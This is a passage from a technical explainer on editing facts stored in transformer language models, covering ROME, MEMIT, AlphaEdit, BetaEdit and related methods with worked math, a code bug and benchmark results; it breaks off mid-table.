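*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau et al., 2020) introduced the rank-one rule two years before ROME, to change what an image-generating network draws. Its method had to find each update by repeated optimisation, whereas the matrix in an MLP layer allows the direct formula above. ROME's successor, MEMIT, has the same aim but replaces the exact condition with a second squared error to be minimised.

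The remaining term, $C$, has to be estimated, because nobody has a list of the keys that a trained model uses for its facts. Meng and colleagues used 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL produced while processing Wikipedia articles. They sampled every kind of token, including commas and the word "the", and averaged $kk^\top$ without subtracting the mean. An average works as well as a sum because $C^{-1}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its scale cancels. $C$ must also be invertible, which Gupta and colleagues point out takes at least 6,400 linearly independent keys in GPT-2 XL, far fewer than the number sampled.

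As a result, $C$ doesn't protect any fact by name. It protects the directions in which ordinary text tends to produce large keys.

### A two-number example

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to edit by hand. Suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

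With this matrix $C$, the first input has four times as much squared activity on ordinary text as the second. We call $(1,0)$ the common key and $(0,1)$ the rare one.

The layer currently returns $Wk = (1,1)$. The edit needs $(1,3)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$. The weighted key is $C^{-1}k = (0.25,\,1)$, and its product with $k$ is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. Dividing the gap by 1.25 gives $L = (0,\,1.6)$, and the update is

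$$L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$. Multiplying it by $(1,1)$ gives $(1,3)$, as required.

The edit changes the layer's output for the common key from $(1,0)$ to $(1,\,0.4)$, a shift of 0.4, and for the rare key from $(0,1)$ to $(0,\,2.6)$, a shift of 1.6. Without $C$, the weighted key would be $(1,1)$, the update would be $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, and both outputs would shift by 1.

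The two shifts add up to 2 with or without $C$, because together they have to close the gap for $(1,1)$. So $C$ can't remove the side effect, but it moves most of the common key's shift to the rare key. Weighted by how active each input is, the squared disturbance falls from $4 \times 1^2 + 1^2 = 5$ to $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$. This helps preserve the model's everyday behaviour, but a subject whose key lies in a rarely used direction is less protected than it would be without $C$.

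The same weighting can make an edit sensitive to wording. Suppose the intended shift is 2, and a rephrased question produces the key $(1,\,1.1)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The layer's output then shifts by $0.4 + 1.6 \times 1.1 = 2.16$ with $C$ and by 2.1 without it, because $C$ gives more weight to the rare input, where the two keys differ.

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They edited several facts about the same subject with a MEMIT-style update, then compared the edit's effect on plain statements with its effect on questions and instructions. The average difference in the edited layer's output was 26.1 with the usual $C$ and 17.4 with the identity matrix in its place. Keys for different subjects were already nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04. Liu and colleagues conclude that $C$ is not needed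 to protect other subjects.

Their evidence applies mainly to edits that change several facts about one subject. When they edited a single fact, the model still gave the new answer after random disturbances to the value of up to about 93, far more than 26.1. With several facts stored in one value, the limit fell to about 23. Even with an average similarity near zero, some pairs of subjects, such as two landmarks in the same city, could also overlap much more.

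### Choosing the key and the value

The formula takes $k$ and $v$ as given, and ROME finds each in a different way.

To get the key, ROME runs the model on the subject's name and records the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at the name's last token. This vector depends on the words before the name, because attention can carry information from them. ROME therefore puts short random prefixes, generated by the model itself, before the name and averages the resulting keys. Meng and colleagues used 20 prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without prefixes, the overall CounterFact score, which is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Using longer prefixes, or three times as many, made almost no difference.

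The words after the name don't affect the key, so a question about the tower's height or architect produces much the same key as one about its city. The edit is meant to change only the location, but the new value replaces the layer's output for almost any question about the Space Needle.

The value therefore has to encode the new location without losing what else the layer provides about the subject. No formula gives such a vector, so ROME searches for one. It keeps every weight fixed, replaces the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps. The quantity to minimise is

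$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_z\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{P}_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,] \,\Big\|\, \mathbb{P}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_z$ stands for the model's predictions with $z$ in place, $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt and $x_j$ is one of the random prefixes. The first term is small when the model gives "Paris" a high probability in all of these contexts.

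The other term is meant to preserve the subject's general meaning. The prompt $p'$ has the form "Space Needle is a", and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-word predictions have moved from the original ones. If the unedited model gave high probability to "tower" or "landmark", this term would penalise a vector that made "restaurant" likely instead, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best $z$ becomes $v$, and the weights stay fixed until the rank-one formula uses $v$ to change them.

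This term addresses a problem that Meng and colleagues call essence drift. After they used constrained fine-tuning to make GPT-2 XL place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as a campus that housed a medical school. The penalty reduces such drift but doesn't prevent it. After a ROME edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that Microsoft had long used the game "as a standard for Microsoft Office". GPT-J, the larger model, still described it as a game.

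The penalty also covers only one prompt, and CounterFact's specificity questions are about other subjects, so neither would reveal that an edit to a tower's city had also changed the model's answer about its architect.

### A fault in the released code

For about two years, some single ROME edits broke the whole model, which then repeated one word endlessly. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the problem to the released code, which didn't match the published formula. The code used the averaged key in some places and $k^o$, the key for the prompt without a prefix, in others:

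$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v - Wk^o)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k^o}$$

Usually, the two keys are similar and the mismatch does little harm. But if they differ greatly, the denominator can come close to zero. In the two-number example, if $k^o$ is $(1,\,-0.2)$, the denominator falls from 1.25 to 0.05, and the bottom row of the update becomes $(16,\,64)$ instead of $(0.4,\,1.6)$.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 XL the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for those that broke the model. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 69 to 26,085 after the worst such edit. With the averaged key used throughout, it rose only to 71.

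Nearly all of the destructive edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. A token in that position has no earlier tokens as context, and its key differs from the key for the same word later in a text. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, don't have this problem because every input starts with a special token.

Correcting the formula kept the model working, but the edit itself did not always work. For these problem subjects in GPT-2 XL, efficacy was only 5%, because the corrected code attached the new fact to the averaged key, while the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix before the test prompts, efficacy rose to 100%, though generalisation reached only 17%.

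The correction changes less for typical facts. Gupta and colleagues found that, across 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the correction raised generalisation from 96.3% to 99.1% and specificity from 75.8% to 80.6%. The scores barely changed on GPT-2 XL. The fault therefore doesn't undermine ROME's original results, which came from single edits, each to a fresh copy of the model.

### How well it worked in 2022

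In the GPT-2 XL tests described earlier, ROME scored 100.0% on efficacy, 96.4% on rewordings and 75.4% on neighbouring subjects, where plain fine-tuning scored only 40.4%. The contrast was sharper on GPT-J, where Meng and colleagues tested 2,000 edits:

| Method (GPT-J) | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
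| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Constrained fine-tuning matched ROME on neighbouring subjects but failed on half of the reworded prompts. Plain fine-tuning succeeded on the reworded prompts but also gave the new answer for almost every neighbouring subject.

Extra training didn't make the hypernetworks' edits specific. Meng and colleagues retrained MEND and De Cao's KnowledgeEditor on data like CounterFact's, and both then scored at least 95% on rewordings in GPT-2 XL, but their scores on neighbouring subjects fell to 5.5% and 6.9%, respectively. The same kind of retraining had put MEND ahead of ROME on rewordings in zsRE, which has a weak specificity test.

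ROME's edits were much weaker on reworded prompts than its high pass rates suggest. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 98 percentage points on the original prompt and by 63 on rewordings.

To test whether the choice of an MLP layer mattered, Meng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the attention weights in a late layer instead. Both kinds of edit could make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. When the prompt asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the attention-edited model's output described it as a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model's output described it as the symbol of Rome. The ROME-edited model's output also placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. These are single examples, but the attention edits generally did worse on reworded prompts.

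Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, for 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic fluency scores were nearly the same, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning. This score measures how varied the word sequences are, so it detects repetition but not awkward or incoherent writing.

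The specificity score also missed a larger problem. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) repeated CounterFact's neighbour test with the edited statement placed before each question. For example, after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", the model had to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is".

| Specificity on GPT-2 XL (%) | Question alone | After the edited statement |
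|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78 | 52 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 |

Some of the drop would occur without editing, because a false statement just before the question also misleads the unedited model. ROME's drop is much larger, with the edited model preferring the inserted answer for 86% of the neighbouring subjects.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such associations "loud facts". In a smaller GPT-2 model edited to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". ROME's mechanism suggests that this happens because naming the Louvre produces the edited key, which adds a strong "Rome" signal to the residual stream. Attention can then carry that signal to later text about something else. The 75.4% on neighbouring subjects therefore holds only when the edited subject is absent from the text.

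Meng and colleagues listed other limits. They had not tested ROME on logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and an edited model makes up supporting details. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for example, GPT-2 XL generated text that named the surgeon Joseph Lister as his collaborator. The researchers warned that such details are plausible but probably false, with no basis in evidence.

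### Edits work in one direction

Using the subject as the key also limits an edit to one direction. If an edit to the subject "Paris" makes it the capital of England, the model should also answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. But that question contains "England" and not "Paris", so it never produces the key that the edit targeted. Meng and colleagues noted that a model stores the two directions separately and that changing both takes two edits.

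Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured the gap in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* with a test set called BAKE. They kept only cases in which the unedited model answered the reversed question with the original fact. The table shows how often ROME-edited models gave the new answer. The yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of England is Paris, also reverse the fact.

| Model | Edited direction (%) | Reverse direction (%) | Reverse, yes or no (%) |
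|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 98.0 | 3.6 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.1 | 0.3 | 35.7 |

The higher scores on yes-or-no questions fit the same explanation, since those questions name Paris and so can produce the edited key. On the open questions, most editing methods didn't even make the desired answer more likely in Llama 3 8B. With IKE, which works through the prompt, the model answered 52% of them correctly.

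The gap between direct and reverse recall is much smaller for facts that a model learns in training. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. The questions differ from BAKE's, so this 9-point gap isn't strictly comparable with the 98-point gap there, but it is far smaller. When they could choose from a list of answers, most of the models in the 2026 study did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. Ordinary training text often states a fact in both directions, whereas a ROME edit supplies only one.

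In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words and, unlike left-to-right models, can draw on words to the right. In LLaDA, attention in the first layer adds the wording of the relation to the subject's position before the MLP layers look up the fact, so the key depends on the relation as well as the subject. If the object is visible and the subject is masked, the key forms at the object's position instead.

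They used this to build an editor that takes a single statement, masks different parts of it, and calculates one value for questions about the subject and another for questions about the object. On the BAKE benchmark, correct answers to reversed questions rose from 22% to 63% in LLaDA and from 20% to 84% in Dream. The editor still has to write a separate key-value pair for each direction.

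## What happens when thousands of facts are edited?

ROME's formula writes one fact at a time, so inserting more means applying it again to the already edited model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that repeated ROME edits to GPT-J worked well for 10 CounterFact facts, but performance began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 edits, the model passed 50.2% of the tests on edited prompts, 50.4% on rewordings and 50.2% on neighbouring subjects. Each test compares only two answers, so a model that chose at random would score about 50% on all three.

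Batch editing inserts many facts by calculating a single change for the whole set. Sequential editing applies changes one after another, as a model's maintainer would need to do when new facts keep arriving. Many tests combine the two by applying a sequence of batches.

### One change for a whole batch

MEMIT calculates one change to $W_{proj}$ for a whole batch of facts. Let $K_0$ hold the keys that should keep their old values $V_0$, and let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, with one column per fact. MEMIT assumes that the original matrix $W$ fits the old pairs with the smallest possible squared error. At that minimum the derivative of $\lVert WK_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$ is zero, which gives the normal equation of least squares:

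$$W K_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$$

The edited matrix $W + \Delta$ should fit the old and new pairs together, so MEMIT minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero again gives

$$(W+\Delta)\big(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\big) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation removes the old values, which nobody could have listed anyway. Write $C_0$ for $K_0K_0^\top$ and $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the gaps between the values the edits need and those the layer currently returns. What remains is $\Delta\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top) = RK_1^\top$, so

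$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\big(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1}$$

MEMIT estimates $C_0$ as ROME does, but in MEMIT the scale of $C_0$ matters because it determines how much weight the old keys get relative to the new ones. MEMIT sets this weight by multiplying the average of $kk^\top$ by a constant, typically 15,000.

The two-number example from the previous section shows the difference between the methods. There $C_0$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the key is $(1,1)$ and the gap is $(0,2)$. MEMIT's update is

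$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.22&0.89\end{pmatrix}$$

MEMIT's update moves the output for the edited key by 1.11 of the required 2, whereas ROME's moves it by the full 2. In exchange, the output for the common key $(1,0)$ shifts by 0.22 instead of 0.4, and the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ by 0.89 instead of 1.6. For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's update scaled down, here to 56%.

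In real models this compromise costs little. Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on single edits to one layer, using a repaired version of ROME. Both had 100% efficacy on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The largest difference was on Llama 2 7B, where generalisation was 96.7% for ROME and 91.7% for MEMIT. They also derived a batch version of ROME, called EMMET, that requires every new pair to fit exactly:

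$$\Delta = R\,\big(K_1^\top C_0^{-1}K_1\big)^{-1}K_1^\top C_0^{-1}$$

EMMET handled batches of up to 10,000 facts about as well as MEMIT, although in practice it needs a small correction because the first matrix it inverts can be nearly singular when the keys overlap. MEMIT's advantage over ROME at scale therefore comes mostly from solving for all the facts together, and much less from accepting an inexact fit.

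### Sharing the change between layers

A single matrix can store only a limited number of edited facts. When Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to one layer, it worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and only 256 in Llama 2 7B. For larger batches, editing several layers worked better in the two GPT models but not in Llama 2.

MEMIT normally edits a run of neighbouring layers that causal tracing picks out, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first uses gradient descent to find, for each fact, a residual-stream state $z$ at the last of these layers, $L$, that makes the model give the new answer. Then it works upwards from the lowest layer. At layer $l$, it measures how far the current state $h^L$ still is from $z$ and asks that layer for an equal share of the remainder:

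$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the change. It then runs the model again, because every later layer now receives different input, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is left. Layer 8 has to supply whatever remains, and no later edit corrects its error.

The table shows the results for 10,000 true facts from zsRE in GPT-J.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
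|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

After 10,000 edits, ROME left the model worse at the edited facts than before and almost unable to answer anything else. But MEMIT had an easier task, since it changed the weights once for all 10,000 facts, while ROME changed them 10,000 times. Plain fine-tuning, which also trained on all the facts together, beat both ROME and MEND.

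After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-J, the model scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on rewordings and 73.7% on neighbouring subjects, where the unedited model scored 83.5%. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, the scores were 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-J reached 99.4% efficacy but made its text so repetitive that its fluency score fell from 622 to 294. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to edit the 10,000 facts, while fine-tuning took about half an hour.

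### Why repeated edits damage a model

Every edit slightly changes the layer's output for other keys. One such change rarely matters, but thousands add up. ROME's formula also has no term for earlier edits, so a later edit can overwrite them.

A second edit in the two-number example illustrates this. Suppose the next fact has the rare key $(0,1)$ and again needs a change of $(0,2)$. With the same $C_0$, MEMIT's formula moves the outputs of both the new key and the previously edited key $(1,1)$ by 1.0. Including the earlier key in $C_0$ reduces the unwanted shift in its output to 0.57, but it also reduces the new key's shift to 0.71, so protecting old edits makes new ones harder.

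Liu, Liu and Li (2026) tested this protection in *BetaEdit*. Without it, 2,000 single edits with CounterFact facts broke LLaMA3-8B, GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and efficacy fell to 0% in all three. With it, efficacy was between 95.6% and 98.0%. The models also kept their general ability, which is more surprising because the extra term covers only the edited facts. Liu and colleagues prove that the total change to the weights is smaller when each update accounts for the earlier keys, provided the edits don't conflict. When updates don't account for the earlier keys, those that share a direction reinforce each other, and the weights drift far from their trained values. Making each update smaller, or protecting random keys instead of the edited ones, slowed the drift but made the edits less successful.

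The damage usually has two stages, which Gupta's group called gradual and catastrophic forgetting in earlier work. At first the model loses some earlier edits and some of its original knowledge. Later it fails abruptly, and after that even new edits don't work.

The ROME results above predate the repair of the mismatched keys in its code, so they probably include some single edits that broke the model on their own. But the repair doesn't remove the gradual damage. With a batch of one, EMMET uses ROME's formula, and in Liu and colleagues' tests its efficacy on LLaMA3-8B still fell to 0% by 5,000 edits, even with protection for earlier facts.

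### Editing only in unused directions

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to keep edits from affecting old facts, rather than balancing old facts against new ones. It confines each edit to directions that the preserved keys don't use, known as the null space of $K_0$.

To find these directions, AlphaEdit splits $C_0$ into perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the preserved keys use it. AlphaEdit collects the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is close to zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and forms the projection

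$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps the part that lies in the unused directions and removes the rest. For a preserved key nothing is left, so $PK_0 = 0$ and $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$. Whatever $\Delta$ is, the old outputs stay the same. AlphaEdit can therefore drop the term for old knowledge and minimise

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2$$

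where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the change small and the third protects those edits. The change that AlphaEdit adds to the weights is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,\big(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

Suppose that in the two-number example the only key to preserve is $(1,0)$. The unused direction is then $(0,1)$, and the smallest change in that direction that closes the gap is

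$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Without the penalty on the size of the change, the output for the edited key $(1,1)$ shifts by the full 2, and the output for $(1,0)$ stays the same. The penalty, which appears as $I$ in the formula, would halve the update in such a small example.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each model in 20 batches of 100. Each cell in the table gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity, in that order.

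| Method | LLaMA3-8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 / 61.4 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 54.2 / 52.1 | 54.6 / 51.2 / 52.7 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 |

AlphaEdit's advantage was largest on LLaMA3-8B, where MEMIT did little better than chance. LLaMA3-8B also kept its scores on six tests of general language ability through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the other editors brought them close to zero after 2,000. But AlphaEdit's specificity on LLaMA3-8B was more than 20 points below the unedited model's, so the edits changed some facts they were not meant to change.

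One reason is that trained models have hardly any unused directions. Liu and colleagues point out that with enough sample text, every eigenvalue of $C_0$ is positive, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below a small threshold, 0.01 in Fang and colleagues' experiments, as zero. As a result, each edit slightly disturbs the preserved keys. Over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, this disturbance kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

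The two-number example shows how that can happen. With the original $C_0$, ordinary text uses the direction $(0,1)$ a little. If AlphaEdit treats that direction as unused, it makes the same update as before, and the rare key shifts by 2. The squared disturbance, weighted by how active each input is, is then 4. ROME minimises this quantity and gets 3.2. AlphaEdit's real threshold for ignoring a direction is far stricter, but a model has thousands of nearly unused directions.

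### How well AlphaEdit holds up

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran AlphaEdit's released code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. After 2,000 edits, their efficacy, generalisation and specificity scores closely matched the published ones on all three original models. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% efficacy and 80.0% specificity.

The method failed on Gemma 2 2B, where efficacy reached only 45.3%. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this distorts the edit. They also list Phi-3 as a failure, but Phi-3 scored only 46.4% on efficacy, 45.0% on generalisation and 54.5% on specificity before any editing. A working model should clearly prefer true answers to false ones before it is edited, as all the others did, so the problem is probably in how the code ran or tested Phi-3.

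The text that edited models write is a larger concern. Published scores suggested that it stayed fluent, but Suresh and Hariharan got incoherent text. This was partly due to a fault in the text-generation code, which also affected unedited models. Replacing the code fixed the output of the unedited models but not that of the edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether AlphaEdit or some remaining fault in the code was responsible. The three main scores would not reveal such damage because they only compare probabilities.

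As the number of edits rose to 10,000, LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

Their conclusion that AlphaEdit has a general limit near 5,000 edits is less secure. At exactly 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored between 48% and 49% on efficacy, which is chance level. By 10,000, GPT-J scored 97.8%. More edits of the same kind should not repair a broken model, and GPT-J's general language scores showed no collapse in between. On a stricter test, Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after 5,000 edits. A fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems at least as likely as a real collapse and recovery.

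### New null-space and geometric methods

Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the penalty for disturbing preserved keys, to limit the leak through directions that are only nearly unused. It also recalculates $P$ every 1,000 edits, counting the keys of earlier edits as preserved knowledge.

They tested it by editing CounterFact facts one at a time, which is harder than editing in batches of 100. An edit passed only if the new answer was the most probable of all possible answers. Every method in the table also protected earlier edits.

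| Efficacy (%) | LLaMA3-8B | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 5,000 edits | 87.1 | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits | 0.0 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
| BetaEdit, 5,000 edits | 89.0 | 96.6 | 90.3 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 0.0 | 27.2 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits | 0.0 | 82.6 | 0.0 |
| BetaEdit, 10,000 edits | 73.2 | 86.0 | 78.5 |

MEMIT kept working through more edits than AlphaEdit on two of the three models. It had done much worse in Fang and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that protecting earlier edits matters at least as much as the projection. BetaEdit also preserved general ability. After 10,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B scored 57.4% on MMLU, close to the 60.1% it had scored after 300 edits in a related test.

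Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell more. LLaMA3-8B answered correctly for 21.8% of neighbouring subjects before editing and 10.2% after 10,000 BetaEdit edits. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 14.0% to 3.8%. A model can therefore keep nearly the same exam scores after 10,000 edits but lose at least half of its accuracy on similar subjects.

Success also depends on each edit having a different subject. When Liu and colleagues attached edits to the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", the keys overlapped so much that efficacy on LLaMA3-8B was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000, even with earlier edits protected. Several edits to one subject would cause similar conflicts. Standard test sets rarely include such edits, but real updates about a company or a politician would.

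*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GEDIT, a later method from some of the same researchers. It is based on the observation that keys cluster in relatively few directions. In LLaMA3-8B and GPT-J, the strongest 1% of directions account for over 23% of the summed strength of all directions. GEDIT blocks any change along the strongest directions and applies a graded penalty to changes along the rest, so it doesn't have to treat weakly used directions as empty.

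It also adjusts the penalty to each fact. For a single MEMIT edit, the share of the required change that reaches the output is

$$\frac{E}{1+E}, \qquad E = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$$

In the two-number example, $E$ is 1.25, so the share is $1.25/2.25$, or 56%, which gives the shift of 1.11 found earlier. Edits to keys in rarely used directions, where $E$ is high, tend to succeed but disturb other facts more, while edits to keys in heavily used directions, where $E$ is low, often fail. MEMIT's usual constant of 15,000 was too strong for LLaMA3-8B and too weak for GPT-J. GEDIT instead sets the penalty for each edit so that $E$ is always the same. With $E = 2$, for example, two thirds of the change gets through.

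Both ideas also work when added to older editors. After 10,000 single CounterFact edits, protecting the strongest directions raised AlphaEdit's efficacy on LLaMA3-8B from 0% to 77.8%. On GPT-J, where AlphaEdit already worked, efficacy rose only from 83.7% to 85.4%. Adjusting the penalty without protecting those directions only delayed AlphaEdit's collapse on LLaMA3-8B from 2,000 edits to 5,000.

GEDIT's tests also help explain why published results for the same editor differ so widely. AlphaEdit failed completely on LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 edits made one at a time, but worked much better in batches of 20 or 200. Batches of 200 require only 50 changes to the weights for the same 10,000 facts, so the number of facts alone is a poor measure of how hard a test was.

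### Optimising the weights directly

The methods described so far all calculate a target state first and then look for weights that produce it. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the model reaches that target. When AlphaEdit spread its changes over five layers of LLaMA3-8B, about a third of the intended change was still missing at the last layer.

They identify two causes. Each layer delivers only about half of its share of the intended change, because the update formula also protects other knowledge. Later layers then weaken and distort what was delivered. If each of five layers supplied exactly half of its share, about a quarter of the change would be missing at the end, which suggests that the first cause accounts for most of the gap. Scaling up every update doesn't solve the problem, because it improves efficacy but reduces specificity.

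DOW-KE drops the target state. An update like MEMIT's is a product $\Delta = RB$, where $B$ depends only on the keys and determines which inputs the edit responds to, and $R$ determines what the edit writes. DOW-KE keeps a version of $B$ that ignores protected directions and trains $R$ in all the edited layers together, judging success by the finished model's answer. The training therefore accounts for any losses between layers.

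After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100, DOW-KE reached 99.9% efficacy, 96.6% generalisation and 78.9% specificity. In the same setting, specificity was 67.9% for AlphaEdit and 75.2% for BLUE, which optimises separate targets for the first and last edited layers. On GPT-2 XL, BLUE's specificity was higher than DOW-KE's, at 76.6% compared with 71.9%. Chen and colleagues took most of the competing scores from earlier papers. They also stopped at 2,000 edits, well before the advantage of BetaEdit and GEDIT appears, so it is unclear which method would withstand the most edits.

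### Fine-tuning on the same scale

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the weights directly instead of calculating them. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) found that it could match or beat specialised editors on large sets of facts after small modifications, such as training only on the words of the new answer.

Yang and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning on one fact at a time overwrites earlier facts. After 1,000 facts, LLaMA3-8B gave the new answer for 96% of the last fifth of the facts but only 51% of the first fifth. When they went through the whole set repeatedly, the model gave the new answer for at least 97% of the facts in each fifth.

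They then fine-tuned 160 different parts of LLaMA3-8B separately and found that tuning almost any one of them could teach the model the new answers. The choice of part had more effect on how well the model handled reworded questions and kept its general ability. The best compromise for LLaMA3-8B was the second MLP matrix in layer 22, far above layers 4 to 8, which MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit.

The table compares the resulting method, LocFT-BF, with MEMIT and AlphaEdit after 3,000 CounterFact edits. The models had to write out their answers. Each cell gives the percentage correct on the edited prompts, the percentage correct on rewordings of those prompts, and the average score on five general benchmarks.

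| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – / – / 57.3 | – / – / 44.8 | – / – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 71.9 / 48.5 / 19.3 | 37.8 / 28.2 / 15.6 | 68.4 / 40.9 / 44.0 |
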